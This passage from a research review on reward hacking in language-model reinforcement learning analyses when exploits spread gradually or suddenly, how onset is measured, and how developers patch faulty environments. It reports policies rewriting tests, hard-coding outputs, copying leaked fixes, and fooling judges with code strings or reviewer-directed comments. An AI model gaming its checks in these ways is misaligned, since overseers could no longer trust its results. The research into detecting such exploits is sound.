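| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| HealthBench | Friendly closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
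| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |

The odds ratio compares how common the habit is among successful and unsuccessful responses. If one in five successful responses contains self-praise (odds of 1 to 4) and one in three unsuccessful ones does (1 to 2), the ratio is 0.5. A ratio below 1, much like a negative conditional advantage, means that the habit tends to accompany failure. Within each set of prompts, the habits with lower ratios started to spread later. This pattern is based on six runs, but it also held when the experimenters changed the size of the bonus.

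The rewarded habits that conflicted most with the task also did the most harm. On HealthBench questions, the policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4, up from 42.8 before training. The policies rewarded for particular words and friendly phrases scored 44.4 and 43.2, and the one rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1. A run can go for more than 400 steps before its worst failure begins.

This complicates the finding that uncommon, harmful triggers fade. In the arithmetic experiment, a trigger earned no extra reward once the policy could solve the problem, so the incentive to use it shrank as the policy improved. In CHERRL, the bonus added half a point regardless of the response's quality, so the habit kept its advantage throughout the run. The difference may also be partly because the phrase experiments stopped at 300 steps.

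Once a habit took hold, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, its frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of onset. The exception was the three-part layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% at every bonus size tested. When the experimenters asked the untrained model for each habit, it produced the layout 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. A habit that is hard for the model to produce spreads slowly, even under the same judge and reward. The experimenters give a range of onset steps as well as a single step because this kind of emergence has no clear starting point. The range was only 4 steps wide in the sharpest run, but 142 for the layout.

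### A weak judge compared with a stronger panel

Judging errors that nobody planted look more like the errors of a reward model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models not used in training scored the same responses against the same rubrics.

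With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly awarded rubric points that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Part of the rise with the weak judge may have occurred because the policy stopped improving and could then gain new points only through the judge's mistakes.

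On HealthBench, used as an outside check, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached about 0.319 and stayed close to it. Unjustified points on medical questions rose by about 25 percentage points for both the 14 and 32 billion parameter policies. Policy size also made little difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

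No single exploit explained the decline. The researchers sorted 53,447 unjustified points into three types. In 36% of cases, the point required several things and the response supplied only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left out, and in 29%, it accepted a related but different claim. These proportions barely changed during training, so the policy was exploiting the same weaknesses more often. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as many.

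Average accuracy again understated the difference between the judges. On responses graded by medical experts, the weak judge scored 76.3 out of 100 on a combined measure of how well it identified passes and failures, and the stronger one scored 80.2. The gap on science questions was similarly small, but this modest difference on a fixed set of responses became large after hundreds of steps of training against each judge.

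A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the responses of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much more padded. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or other faults. The rubric was a proxy too, and the panel's rubric scores alone would not have shown this.

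Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning signal that doesn't need a panel. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This difference shrank while the policy was learning the rubric's criteria, and stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four main runs. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. Because the signal tracks the rubric, it can't detect faults in the rubric. The researchers trained only one policy per setting, and the models on their panel may share blind spots with the judges.

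### Which errors go with which shape

Scoring programs produced every shape in these experiments, including the gradual decline from padding. Language-model judges produced a slow loss of quality in one study and rapid takeovers in another. Learned scorers may still tend toward gradual decline, but the type of scorer alone is not enough to predict the shape.

Scoring errors that the policy can't easily trigger, including random mistakes and some systematic ones, mostly cause delay. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range. Most policies never learned to hit the range reliably, and their true reward rose later than usual but didn't level off far below the normal result.

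When the error is easy to trigger and doesn't interfere with the task, a plateau is more likely. The policy soon passes almost every time, so the verifier's rewards no longer help it improve. Restoring an accurate signal for even a small part of training can then help a lot. In the arithmetic experiment, using the exact verifier once every ten steps mostly removed the plateaus. Preventing the collapse with "python" required using it every second step.

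Collapse happens only when the rewarded behaviour conflicts with the task. If the behaviour is common at the start, the collapse can begin almost at once. If it is rare, it may disappear as the policy improves, or spread hundreds of steps later if the reward for it never shrinks. The change is slower if the policy can adopt the behaviour a little at a time, or has difficulty producing it, than if the behaviour is a trick that either works or doesn't.

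These features are hard to use for forecasting when a scorer has several errors at once. OLMo recovered from a verifier that rejected English and plateaued with one that rewarded "Certainly". When the researchers combined the two errors, with the rejection taking priority, OLMo collapsed completely. The same combination only delayed Qwen, because it switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly".

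## Why the same run can look sudden or gradual

Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against the policy's distance from its starting point. Researchers who study exploits in programming tasks usually plot the hack rate against training steps. Some of the disagreement between the gradual and sudden models comes from this choice of horizontal axis, because an exploit's takeover that looks sudden when plotted against steps can look gradual when plotted against distance.

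### Steps, KL divergence and proxy reward

Consider a policy that changes in only one way, by using an exploit more often. Its hacks and its honest responses stay as they were, and only the mix shifts. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is then

h log(h/h₀) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − h₀)).

Any other change to the policy, such as longer honest answers, adds to the KL, so the formula gives the minimum KL at which a policy can reach hack rate h. The table lists this minimum for h₀ = 0.01%. The step counts assume that the log-odds of hacking grow by 0.1 per step.

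| Hack rate | Step | Least KL (nats) | Distance d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 70 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 92 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 114 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 138 | 9.1 | 3.0 |

A complete takeover requires 9.2 nats of KL. The first 70 steps account for only 0.6 nats, and the next 44 account for 7.4. Plotted against KL, the hack rate has no sudden jump. After it passes 1%, it never rises by more than about 22 percentage points per nat, and at the halfway mark it rises by about 11. Because the formula has no term for time, a takeover that happens in one step and one spread over a thousand steps trace the same curve against KL. The plot therefore can't show how fast a takeover happens, which is what the sudden model is about.

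A full takeover takes log(1/h₀) nats, where h₀ is the exploit's starting frequency, so rarer exploits look even more gradual. The takeover takes 13.8 nats if the exploit starts at one in a million, compared with 3.0 if it starts at 5%.

How gradual a takeover looks also depends on how far the run goes. The best-of-n experiments reached about 10 nats, so a takeover would fill nearly the whole plot. In a reinforcement learning run that moved 100 nats, the same takeover would fill less than a tenth of the axis and look fairly steep.

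The best-of-n experiments could also detect exploits that weren't too rare. If one response in 10,000 used a trick that always got the highest proxy score, the best of 1,000 responses would use it on about 10% of prompts, and the best of 23,000 on about 90%. The formula that Gao and colleagues had chosen from smaller samples still held at n = 60,000, where a low-quality trick this common would have pulled gold reward well below the curve. This suggests that no such trick worked on their reward models for most prompts, but the test can't rule out much rarer ones.

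The choice of axis doesn't explain the smooth curves from their reinforcement learning runs. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. Plotting gold reward against steps would therefore give much the same picture. With a KL penalty, KL levels off while training continues, so a long flat stretch on a plot against steps shrinks to almost a single point on a plot against KL.

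Gao and colleagues also suggest using proxy reward to measure how hard training has optimized, and reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike on that axis. Plotting true reward against proxy reward is also useful for studying exploits. Suppose a policy solves 60% of problems honestly when an exploit that always passes begins to replace its responses at random. Proxy and true reward rise together to 0.60, then true reward falls in a straight line, reaching zero when proxy reward reaches 1. If the exploit replaces only failed attempts, true reward stays at 0.60 because no correct solutions are lost. In both cases the plot has a corner where the exploit starts, however slowly it spreads. Under gradual decline, the curve bends away from the diagonal little by little.

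### Averaging over exploits and over runs

A smooth curve can also be the sum of many sudden changes. Suppose ten exploits each work on a different tenth of the prompts and earn no true reward. Each spreads along the same logistic curve, going from 10% to 90% of responses on its own prompts in 44 steps. The exploits reach 50% at steps 100, 140 and so on up to 460. Meanwhile, average true reward on honest responses rises from 0.2 toward 0.8, following 0.8 − 0.6e^(−t/100) after t steps.

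| Step | Overall hack rate | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 120 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 200 | 30% | 0.50 |
| 280 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 360 | 70% | 0.24 |
| 440 | 90% | 0.08 |

The overall hack rate climbs in almost a straight line, and true reward rises, peaks and falls much as the gradual model predicts, even though no single group of prompts changed gradually. The leaky test suites that Zhang describes, where the tests for each problem accept different wrong programs, could produce a curve like this. If the exploits were 100 steps apart, the overall hack rate would look like a staircase instead.

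A developer can check for this by plotting each group of prompts separately. Pooling can also mislead in the opposite direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that pooling easy and hard test items can make smoother changes within each group look like a sudden threshold.

Averaging over random seeds has a similar effect. In the earlier example, an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million, each step samples 1,000 responses, and the exploit's log-odds grow by 0.1 per step after discovery. At step 1,000, about 58% of runs have switched to the exploit and the rest still almost never use it. The mean hack rate is therefore about 58%, although only about one run in 50 has a rate between 10% and 90%. The mean curve climbs gradually over thousands of steps, even though each run switches abruptly.

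It therefore helps to see the individual runs, or at least the spread of their onsets. Deng and colleagues compare both the median onset of repeated runs and the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of the runs have switched. The 20th percentile gives a more cautious estimate of how long a recipe can safely run.

### Where onset falls

Even for a single curve, the onset of hacking depends on the threshold used to define it. With an initial hack rate h₀ of 0.01% and a growth rate of 0.1 per step, the hack rate passes 2% at step 53 and 50% at step 92. If growth were five times slower, these two crossings would be about 195 steps apart instead of 39.

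*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sets its 12 pairs of thresholds between these two. Onset requires the average gap between proxy and gold reward to reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, which means that 16%, 20% or 24% of all responses earned the 0.5 bonus for the rewarded habit. The habit must also appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the responses with a near-perfect training score. If the habit were as common in those responses as in all responses, onset in the example above would fall between steps 76 and 84, depending on the pair.

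The range of possible onsets can be wide for different reasons. It was wide for the three-part layout because the habit spread slowly, and for the rewarded words on the same prompts because some of those words already appeared in ordinary responses.

The choice of threshold can reverse the order of two runs. The layout reached onset at step 301, before self-praise at step 478, but it spread so slowly that it would probably not have passed one half until after step 600. Self-praise spread much faster and would probably have passed one half first.

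Human labels also support the idea that onset is a stretch of training rather than a single step. Five of the CHERRL experimenters read 120 responses from before, around and after onset, without knowing which was which, and marked the habit in each as absent, emerging or dominant. All five agreed on 71% of the responses, and all but one of the 35 disagreements were between neighbouring labels.

A low threshold gives an earlier warning but raises more false alarms. Suppose the underlying hack rate stays at 1% and each step samples 256 responses. By chance, about one step in 20 will show a rate above 2%, so a rule that dates onset to the first crossing would soon mark one even though the underlying rate had not changed. A threshold of 50% avoids this, but it would never detect an onset in a policy whose hack rate settles at 20%.

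Runs that never cross the threshold can also make a forecast look better than it is. When Deng and colleagues used repeated runs to estimate the median onset of eight recipes, the error for the recipe with the lowest learning rate was zero. Probably hardly any of that recipe's runs crossed the threshold, so nearly all were assigned the last step as their onset. Without that recipe, the method's average error rises from 24% to 27%.

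### When the metric creates the jump

A similar dispute arose over how language models improve with size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

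To illustrate their argument, suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. As models get larger, the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, so the average number of correct tokens rises from 2.5 to 3.5 to 4.5. The share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden gain in ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two arithmetic tasks. Accuracy on longer answers seemed to jump, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which give an answer either full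 credit or none.

In reinforcement learning, a verifier that requires a program to pass every test is an all-or-nothing metric. If a policy has a 99% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, about 90% of its programs pass them all. If that chance slips to 90%, only about 35% do. A true reward that counts only perfect programs can therefore fall steeply because of a small, general loss of skill, without any exploit. Partial credit for each test would show the slow decline.

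The definition of a hack can create a jump in the same way. In one of their environments, Deng and colleagues count a program as a hack only if it passes every test shown in the prompt and none of the hidden ones. A program that passes the visible tests and a single hidden one goes into a separate class. If a policy drifted slowly from general solutions toward memorized answers, its hack rate would stay near zero until the end of the drift and then rise sharply. The rule is sensible for catching clear cheating but poorly suited to judging how sudden the change was.

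Schaeffer and colleagues identify a secondary cause: samples can be too small to detect a low score. This applies to rare exploits too. A developer who samples enough responses, or plots the log-odds of hacking instead of the rate, may find steady growth where the ordinary plot showed no hacking and then a sudden jump.

The argument fails when the policy changes its strategy. Schaeffer and colleagues score the same outputs differently, whereas in a takeover the outputs themselves change. A test file is rigged under any metric, and partial credit can't restore a solution that the policy no longer writes. If a hack is clearly defined, the hack rate doesn't distort the change either, because it is a plain average that estimates the probability that the policy uses the exploit. When it goes from 10% to 90% in 44 steps, that probability really has changed by that much. Log-odds turn the curve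 into a straight line and make the early growth easier to see, but correct solutions still disappear within the same 44 steps.

Wu and Tang's runs show this most clearly, because their policies largely stopped rewriting the tests and later resumed. Rescaling the axes can change how steep each stage looks, but it can't remove the reversal.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible, and later work disputes how far their explanation goes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) follows models through pretraining and scores them on multiple-choice exams using accuracy and two continuous measures. All three measures improve abruptly once the pretraining loss falls below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation,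 still show discontinuities when the metric is changed.

One way to tell whether a particular change was sudden is to look for jumps in several continuous measures at once. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) does this for small models in training, and treats such jumps in word length, vocabulary, KL divergence and other measures as evidence of a real reorganization. KL divergence plotted against steps could help reveal exploits in the same way. In the first table it climbs from 0.6 to 8.0 nats between steps 70 and 114, and a developer could notice that without knowing which exploit to look for. Ordinary learning also raises KL, so the signal would be clearest in a run whose KL had been growing slowly.

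## What training runs of thousands of steps have shown

The controlled studies of exploits described so far stopped after roughly 100 to 625 steps. Researchers have done longer runs mostly to improve reasoning, so they published benchmark scores rather than hack rates. Companies that train large models repair faulty environments during training, which changes how the run unfolds.

### How long the runs are

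Some experiments on hacking are very short. A standard run in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) lasts 24 steps. Its 103 programming problems come with deliberately wrong tests, which the policy can pass by exiting before they run or by hard-coding the expected outputs. The prompt hints at both exploits. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave similar hints in a 2025 experiment on the company's production coding environments, where they defined the onset of hacking as the point when the hack rate reached 2%. Hints make an exploit more common from the start, so runs like these mostly show how training amplifies an exploit, not how the policy discovers it.

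Researchers at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 3,000 steps with a recipe called ProRL. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued that run for another 535 steps. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) includes runs of about 1,400 updates, and *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) extends runs of 200 steps to 750 and 900. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues describe about 600 steps with a larger model, which has 106 billion parameters. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from Xiaomi, covers a model with about a trillion parameters and includes a timeline of 30 steps.

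| Study | Policy | Scorer | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2.6* | 1.02 trillion parameters | Tests, rules and judges, with audits | 30 on the timeline | Benchmark scores rose |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | 4 billion | Flawed checks of explanations | 150 | Gradual decline, stall or no harm |
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini and a 3-billion Llama | Tests the policy can rewrite | 200 | Failed hacks, retreat, then takeover |
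| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7 billion | Weak rubric judge | 450 | Peak at step 200, then slow decline |
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7 and 7 billion | Answer check with a planted error | 500 | Delay, plateau or collapse |
| Senghaas and colleagues | 106 billion | Tests, rules and a judge | About 600 | Benchmark scores still rising |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Up to 8 billion | Test file the policy can edit | At most about 625 | Takeover within 100 steps, or none |
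| *Beyond Repeated Sampling* | A model that suggests ideas to a second model | Success of the second model | 750 and 900 | Plateau, with one late collapse |
| *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* | 3 billion | Answer accuracy | About 1,400 | Stable, or collapse at step 320 with a higher learning rate |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Checks in five task families | 3,535 | Plateau |

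*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the timing of several failures that nobody planted. With one yes-or-no judge, 5 of 10 seeds collapsed on mathematics problems within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty answers. Proxy and true reward separated from about step 250 with a program that checked logic puzzles, and near step 450 with a judge trained for the purpose. In the rubric experiments with planted habits, the latest onset was at step 478. None of these failures began after step 500, but few controlled runs continued much past that point, so this is weak evidence that later failures don't occur.

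Steps are also a poor unit for comparing runs, because the number of responses per step varies by a factor of about a hundred. The next table shows how many responses each run used for training, and the chance that at least one of them contained an exploit that initially appears in one in a million responses.

| Run | Responses per step | Total | Chance of sampling the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
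| LeetCode environment, 200 steps | 256 | 51,200 | 5% |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, 30 steps | 25,088 | 0.75 million | 53% |
| Senghaas and colleagues, 600 steps | 4,096 | 2.5 million | 91% |
| ProRL, first 3,000 steps | 8,192 | 24.6 million | Over 99.9% |

The 30 steps of the Xiaomi run gave the policy about 15 times as many chances to find a rare exploit as the 200 steps on LeetCode. Its responses are also much longer, at 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, and contain many separate actions. But once the policy finds an exploit, it takes repeated updates to make the exploit common. If each update added 0.1 to the log-odds, 30 updates would multiply the odds of an exploit by only about 20, from one in a million to one in 50,000. A run with few steps and many samples per step could therefore find an exploit but finish before it spread, unless each update moved the policy further than that.

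Three of the long or large runs discard prompts on which every response passes or every response fails. This filter probably helps rare exploits spread, because it keeps prompts on which one hack passes and every honest attempt fails.

### Reasoning runs that level off

The ProRL run is the best evidence on what happens after thousands of steps. At step 3,000, the model scored 61.69 on mathematics, 52.00 on programming and 61.29 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles. After 225 more steps, the scores were 62.08, 52.26 and 62.10. After 535 more, they were 62.02, 52.74 and 61.45. The largest drop, 0.65 points on Reasoning Gym, left that score slightly above its level at step 3,000, though Liu and colleagues describe the results as stagnation and degradation.

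Several explanations fit numbers this flat. One is that each step adds less as training continues. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that, over the range it fits, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same amount to the score. By this rule, going from step 3,000 to step 3,535 should add only about 7% of that amount.

The second explanation is that the run had reached the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, which is almost flat there. If the policy had been exactly at the peak at step 3,000, and its distance from the start had kept growing in proportion to steps, it would have lost only about 1.5% of its total gain by step 3,535, which would be hard to see in benchmark scores. There is no way to check the distance, because the ProRL recipe periodically resets the reference policy, so any KL divergence measured during training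 covers only the steps since the last reset.

Liu and colleagues offer a third explanation, which is that the policy misses many correct answers when it samples only 16 responses per prompt. An update that raises the probability of the sampled answers can lower the probability of the missed ones, and this effect shrinks with more responses. When they continued from the same checkpoint with 512 responses per prompt, the scores reached 63.03, 54.20 and 63.09 after 191 steps.

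That result counts against the second explanation, at least if the checks were at fault. The reward came from the same checks in both continuations, and larger groups would have exposed any flaws in them sooner, yet the benchmark scores improved. However, each continuation appears to be a single run. The average gain was a third of a percentage point in a significance test on more than 10,000 problem results, but that test measures variation between problems, not between training runs. The benchmarks also mostly check final answers or test results, so a policy that guessed well or wrote programs only to pass the tests might not score any worse.

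Researchers who fit curves to reasoning runs usually choose curves that can't turn down. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the pass rate as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the starting pass rate, A the level the curve approaches, C_mid the compute at which half of the gain has arrived, and B the steepness. With A above R₀, R only rises. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours and use the pass rate on 1,000 held-out prompts, measured every 100 steps. Because this is a pass rate, an exploit that also worked on the held-out prompts would look like progress.

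Tests of such curves can also cover only a short stretch of training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits the S-shaped curve and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, then extends both to step 350, which is only 1.75 times as many steps. Both curves fit the observed range well.

Senghaas and colleagues measured five benchmarks every 15 steps and saw no plateau; the scores were generally still rising when they stopped. The rule-based check in their mathematics scorer rejected some correct answers, so they had a language-model judge review every rejection. The judge couldn't reject correct answers that the rule had accepted, but it could wrongly accept incorrect ones, so a policy could have learned to persuade it. The rising benchmark scores suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale within 600 steps, but there is no published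 count of wrongly accepted answers.

### Sudden collapses without an exploit

Long runs also fail suddenly for reasons unrelated to the scorer. In large systems, some machines generate responses while others update the policy, so the responses often come from a slightly outdated version of the policy. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* reports four runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, at learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, that stayed stable for about 1,400 updates. With the same delay and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, 25% above the highest stable rate, training collapsed after 320 updates.

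The experimenters tracked how closely the gradients aligned, hoping to predict the collapse. Near the boundary between stable and unstable settings, alignment gave limited warning because it first fell to the level of a stable run and then rose only around the time the reward dropped.

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* reports a late collapse that could be mistaken for an exploit. The trained model suggests ideas for solving mathematics problems, and a second model uses them to write answers. The share of hard problems that the second model solved at least once in 128 attempts climbed for about 200 steps and then stayed at 0.38 to 0.40. Later, one of the runs collapsed. Around the same time, the trained model's output became much more random, and by about step 720 some 60% of its responses hit the length limit before finishing. Its KL divergence from the reference policy was also growing, so a developer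 watching only that measure for signs of an exploit would have raised a false alarm.

Proxy reward usually distinguishes unstable training from a spreading exploit, because it falls along with true reward only in the first case. Senghaas and colleagues had to correct for a related problem, in which the generating and training machines gave the same tokens different probabilities even with identical parameters. Without the correction, runs could crash several days in. A list of sudden failures from long runs is evidence about proxy rewards only if it separates instability from exploits.

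### Finding and patching exploits during training

Developers of large coding agents expect exploits and look for them before and during training. Some remove leaked solutions after early runs, as the developers of *Maco-RL* did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model-based judge that examines the code and the verifier for signs of hacking whenever a submission passes the tests during training. A submission that the judge classes as a successful hack gets zero reward. Other judges compare groups of attempts, looking for similar programs with different grades and for tasks that no attempt solves.

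*MiMo-V2.6* gives the most detailed account. In early experiments, agents that were supposed to repair a bug installed a newer release of the software and copied the fix, or looked it up in the project's public discussions. Xiaomi's developers rewrote these cases so that the model notices the faulty reasoning and returns to the task, then added them to the data for a training stage before reinforcement learning. They also cut off network access and cleared build files and caches that could contain the answer. They then had a separate agent attack the cleaned environments. It found many exploits that had not come up in training, and further rounds of cleaning kept exposing more. The developers stopped only when the agent could no longer cheat in any environment.

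During the run, a grading agent compared attempts at the same task and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked answer. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both the larger model and a smaller one. Over the same period, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

Under Li and colleagues' condition, a grader can suppress an exploit without catching every use of it. A grader that catches 70% of the uses suppresses the exploit once the policy's average reward passes 0.3. But a version of the exploit that the grader never recognizes still earns full reward and can spread. Xiaomi's 2% includes only the hacks that the grader confirmed. Its developers audited samples separately because they expected the policy to find shortcuts they had missed.

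A slower kind of decline also appeared in the same project. In a smaller experiment, the developers trained policies on programming tasks with and without the grading agent. Auditors found that the policies trained without it increasingly relaxed validation, hid errors and changed settings to suit the tests. Each workaround made the code a little more likely to pass and a little worse. No single trick took over, although the scorer was mostly a set of tests.

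*Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned, while training on search tasks, to put strings of increasingly complex code into its answers. This confused the language-model judge into accepting the answers. After the researchers added a general check on style, they saw no further hacking of this kind in follow-up runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the fullest account of patching at a large company. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview. The policy had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The developers went back to a checkpoint from before the policy learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training. The paper gives no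 hack rates or step numbers, so the habits could have spread abruptly or built up over the three days.

By that spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and hacks and configuration errors were appearing faster than it could fix them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems including hacking and broken tasks. Some flaws had stayed in training longer than necessary because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic repeated that hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

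### The sawtooth

Repeated patching should produce a curve that neither the gradual nor the sudden model describes. Suppose an exploit starts at 0.01% and its log-odds grow by 0.1 per step. The developers notice it when it reaches 10%, at about step 70, and then need time to repair the environment. The table shows how much that delay matters.

| Step at which the repair takes effect | Hack rate just before the repair | Average hack rate until then |
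|---|---|---|
| 80 | 23% | 3% |
| 90 | 45% | 7% |
| 100 | 69% | 12% |

After the repair, the exploit stops earning reward and the policy gradually abandons it. True reward recovers, unless the policy has forgotten how to solve the problems honestly. Then the next exploit becomes more common. The hack rate rises and falls repeatedly, and true reward dips with each rise. Averaged over the whole run, the loss of true reward is a few percent and looks almost constant, and its size depends mainly on how quickly the developers repair each exploit. Under the gradual model, true reward would peak only once, and under the sudden model it would fall once and stay down.

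The spikes in the hack rate need not be evenly spaced. If practice with one exploit makes the next more likely, and the next one starts at 1%, it reaches 23% after 34 steps instead of 80. Khalifa and colleagues found that habits from a number puzzle carried over to programming problems, which suggests that this can happen. Anthropic's backlog is another cause. If new exploits open faster than developers close the old ones, the spikes overlap and the hack rate climbs fairly smoothly. Discarding part of a run, as Anthropic did in February, removes a spike from the final model's history.

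Some patches reduce the score of an exploit without removing it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tests this in simulated rule systems, such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, where new rules are generated to close each loophole as it appears. In five of these systems, the researchers extended training from 10 to 100 iterations. The highest scores mostly came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Many of the new rules banned an exploit's wording but not its mechanism, so later outputs often used the same mechanism less visibly and scored lower. Lower peaks in such a run would look like progress to anyone who tracks only the score.

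### Gaps in the published record

Up to about 3,500 steps, the long reasoning runs fit the rising half of the gradual model and a score that keeps growing with the logarithm of compute equally well. None has shown the long decline that the gradual model predicts. Their scorers were mostly answer checks and unit tests, while Gao and colleagues found the gradual model's curve with reward models. The closest case to the predicted decline is the slow one under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge. The published record is consistent with exploits that start out rare, become more common and are then repaired. Developers of production runs repair exploits when they find them, so there is no public record of what would have happened without the repair.

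The personal report *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025) describes 24 runs of 3,000 steps in which accuracy always began to fall between about step 1,500 and step 1,667, whatever the reward. However, it explicitly labels only a 50-step run as real training. It lists about 96 GPU-hours for the 24 runs. If that is the total, each step used less than five seconds of one GPU's time, which is very little for generating and scoring a batch of responses. The 24 runs may not have trained a language model at all, so they can't count as evidence of late tipping points.

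Other comparisons cover only the start and end of training. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model with much more reinforcement learning, and finds substantially more hacking in R1-Zero. Two points can't show whether the rate rose steadily or jumped. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* proposes measuring how the hack rate changes with the amount of reinforcement learning.

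The main obstacle to estimating how much the onset varies between seeds is the compute required. Senghaas and colleagues' 600 steps took about 1,500 seconds each on 480 GPUs, or roughly ten days and 120,000 GPU-hours. Running five seeds would take about 600,000 GPU-hours, and researchers would have to leave a known exploit open throughout.

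## What each model implies for extrapolating a fitted curve

A developer partway through a run has some measurements of true reward and wants to know how much longer to train. If the proxy is slightly wrong in many places, those measurements are enough to estimate where the peak lies. They give almost no information about an exploit that the policy hasn't found yet, so the developer has to forecast how long the policy will take to find it. If the exploit is already present at a low rate, a large enough sample can show how fast it is growing.

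### Forecasting the peak

Under the gradual model, the forecast needs only α and β. Dividing the reinforcement learning formula by d gives R/d = α − β log d, so a plot of R/d against log d is a straight line with slope −β, which two measurements determine. With the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 1, β = 0.3), gold reward is 1.85 at d = 2.58 and 2.62 at d = 5.16, so R/d is 0.716 and 0.508. Log d increases by 0.693 between the two points, which gives β = 0.208/0.693 = 0.30 and a forecast peak at d = 10.3.

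The forecast is sensitive to measurement noise. Overestimating the second gold reward by 0.1 would move the forecast to d = 13.2, and underestimating it by 0.1 would move it to 8.4. Because the curve is flat near its top, stopping at either point would still give up no more than 4% of the possible gain. A developer who distrusts the fit can stop at three quarters of the forecast distance and still keep 97% of the gain if the forecast was right.

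The fit carries over only if the rest of the run resembles the part the developer measured. The reward model has to stay the same, because the coefficients are specific to it and its training data. The algorithm has to stay the same too. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same change in reward, and that its gold reward peaks higher. A best-of-n experiment therefore can't supply the coefficients for a training run. They mostly used default PPO settings and warn that other settings might produce different trends.

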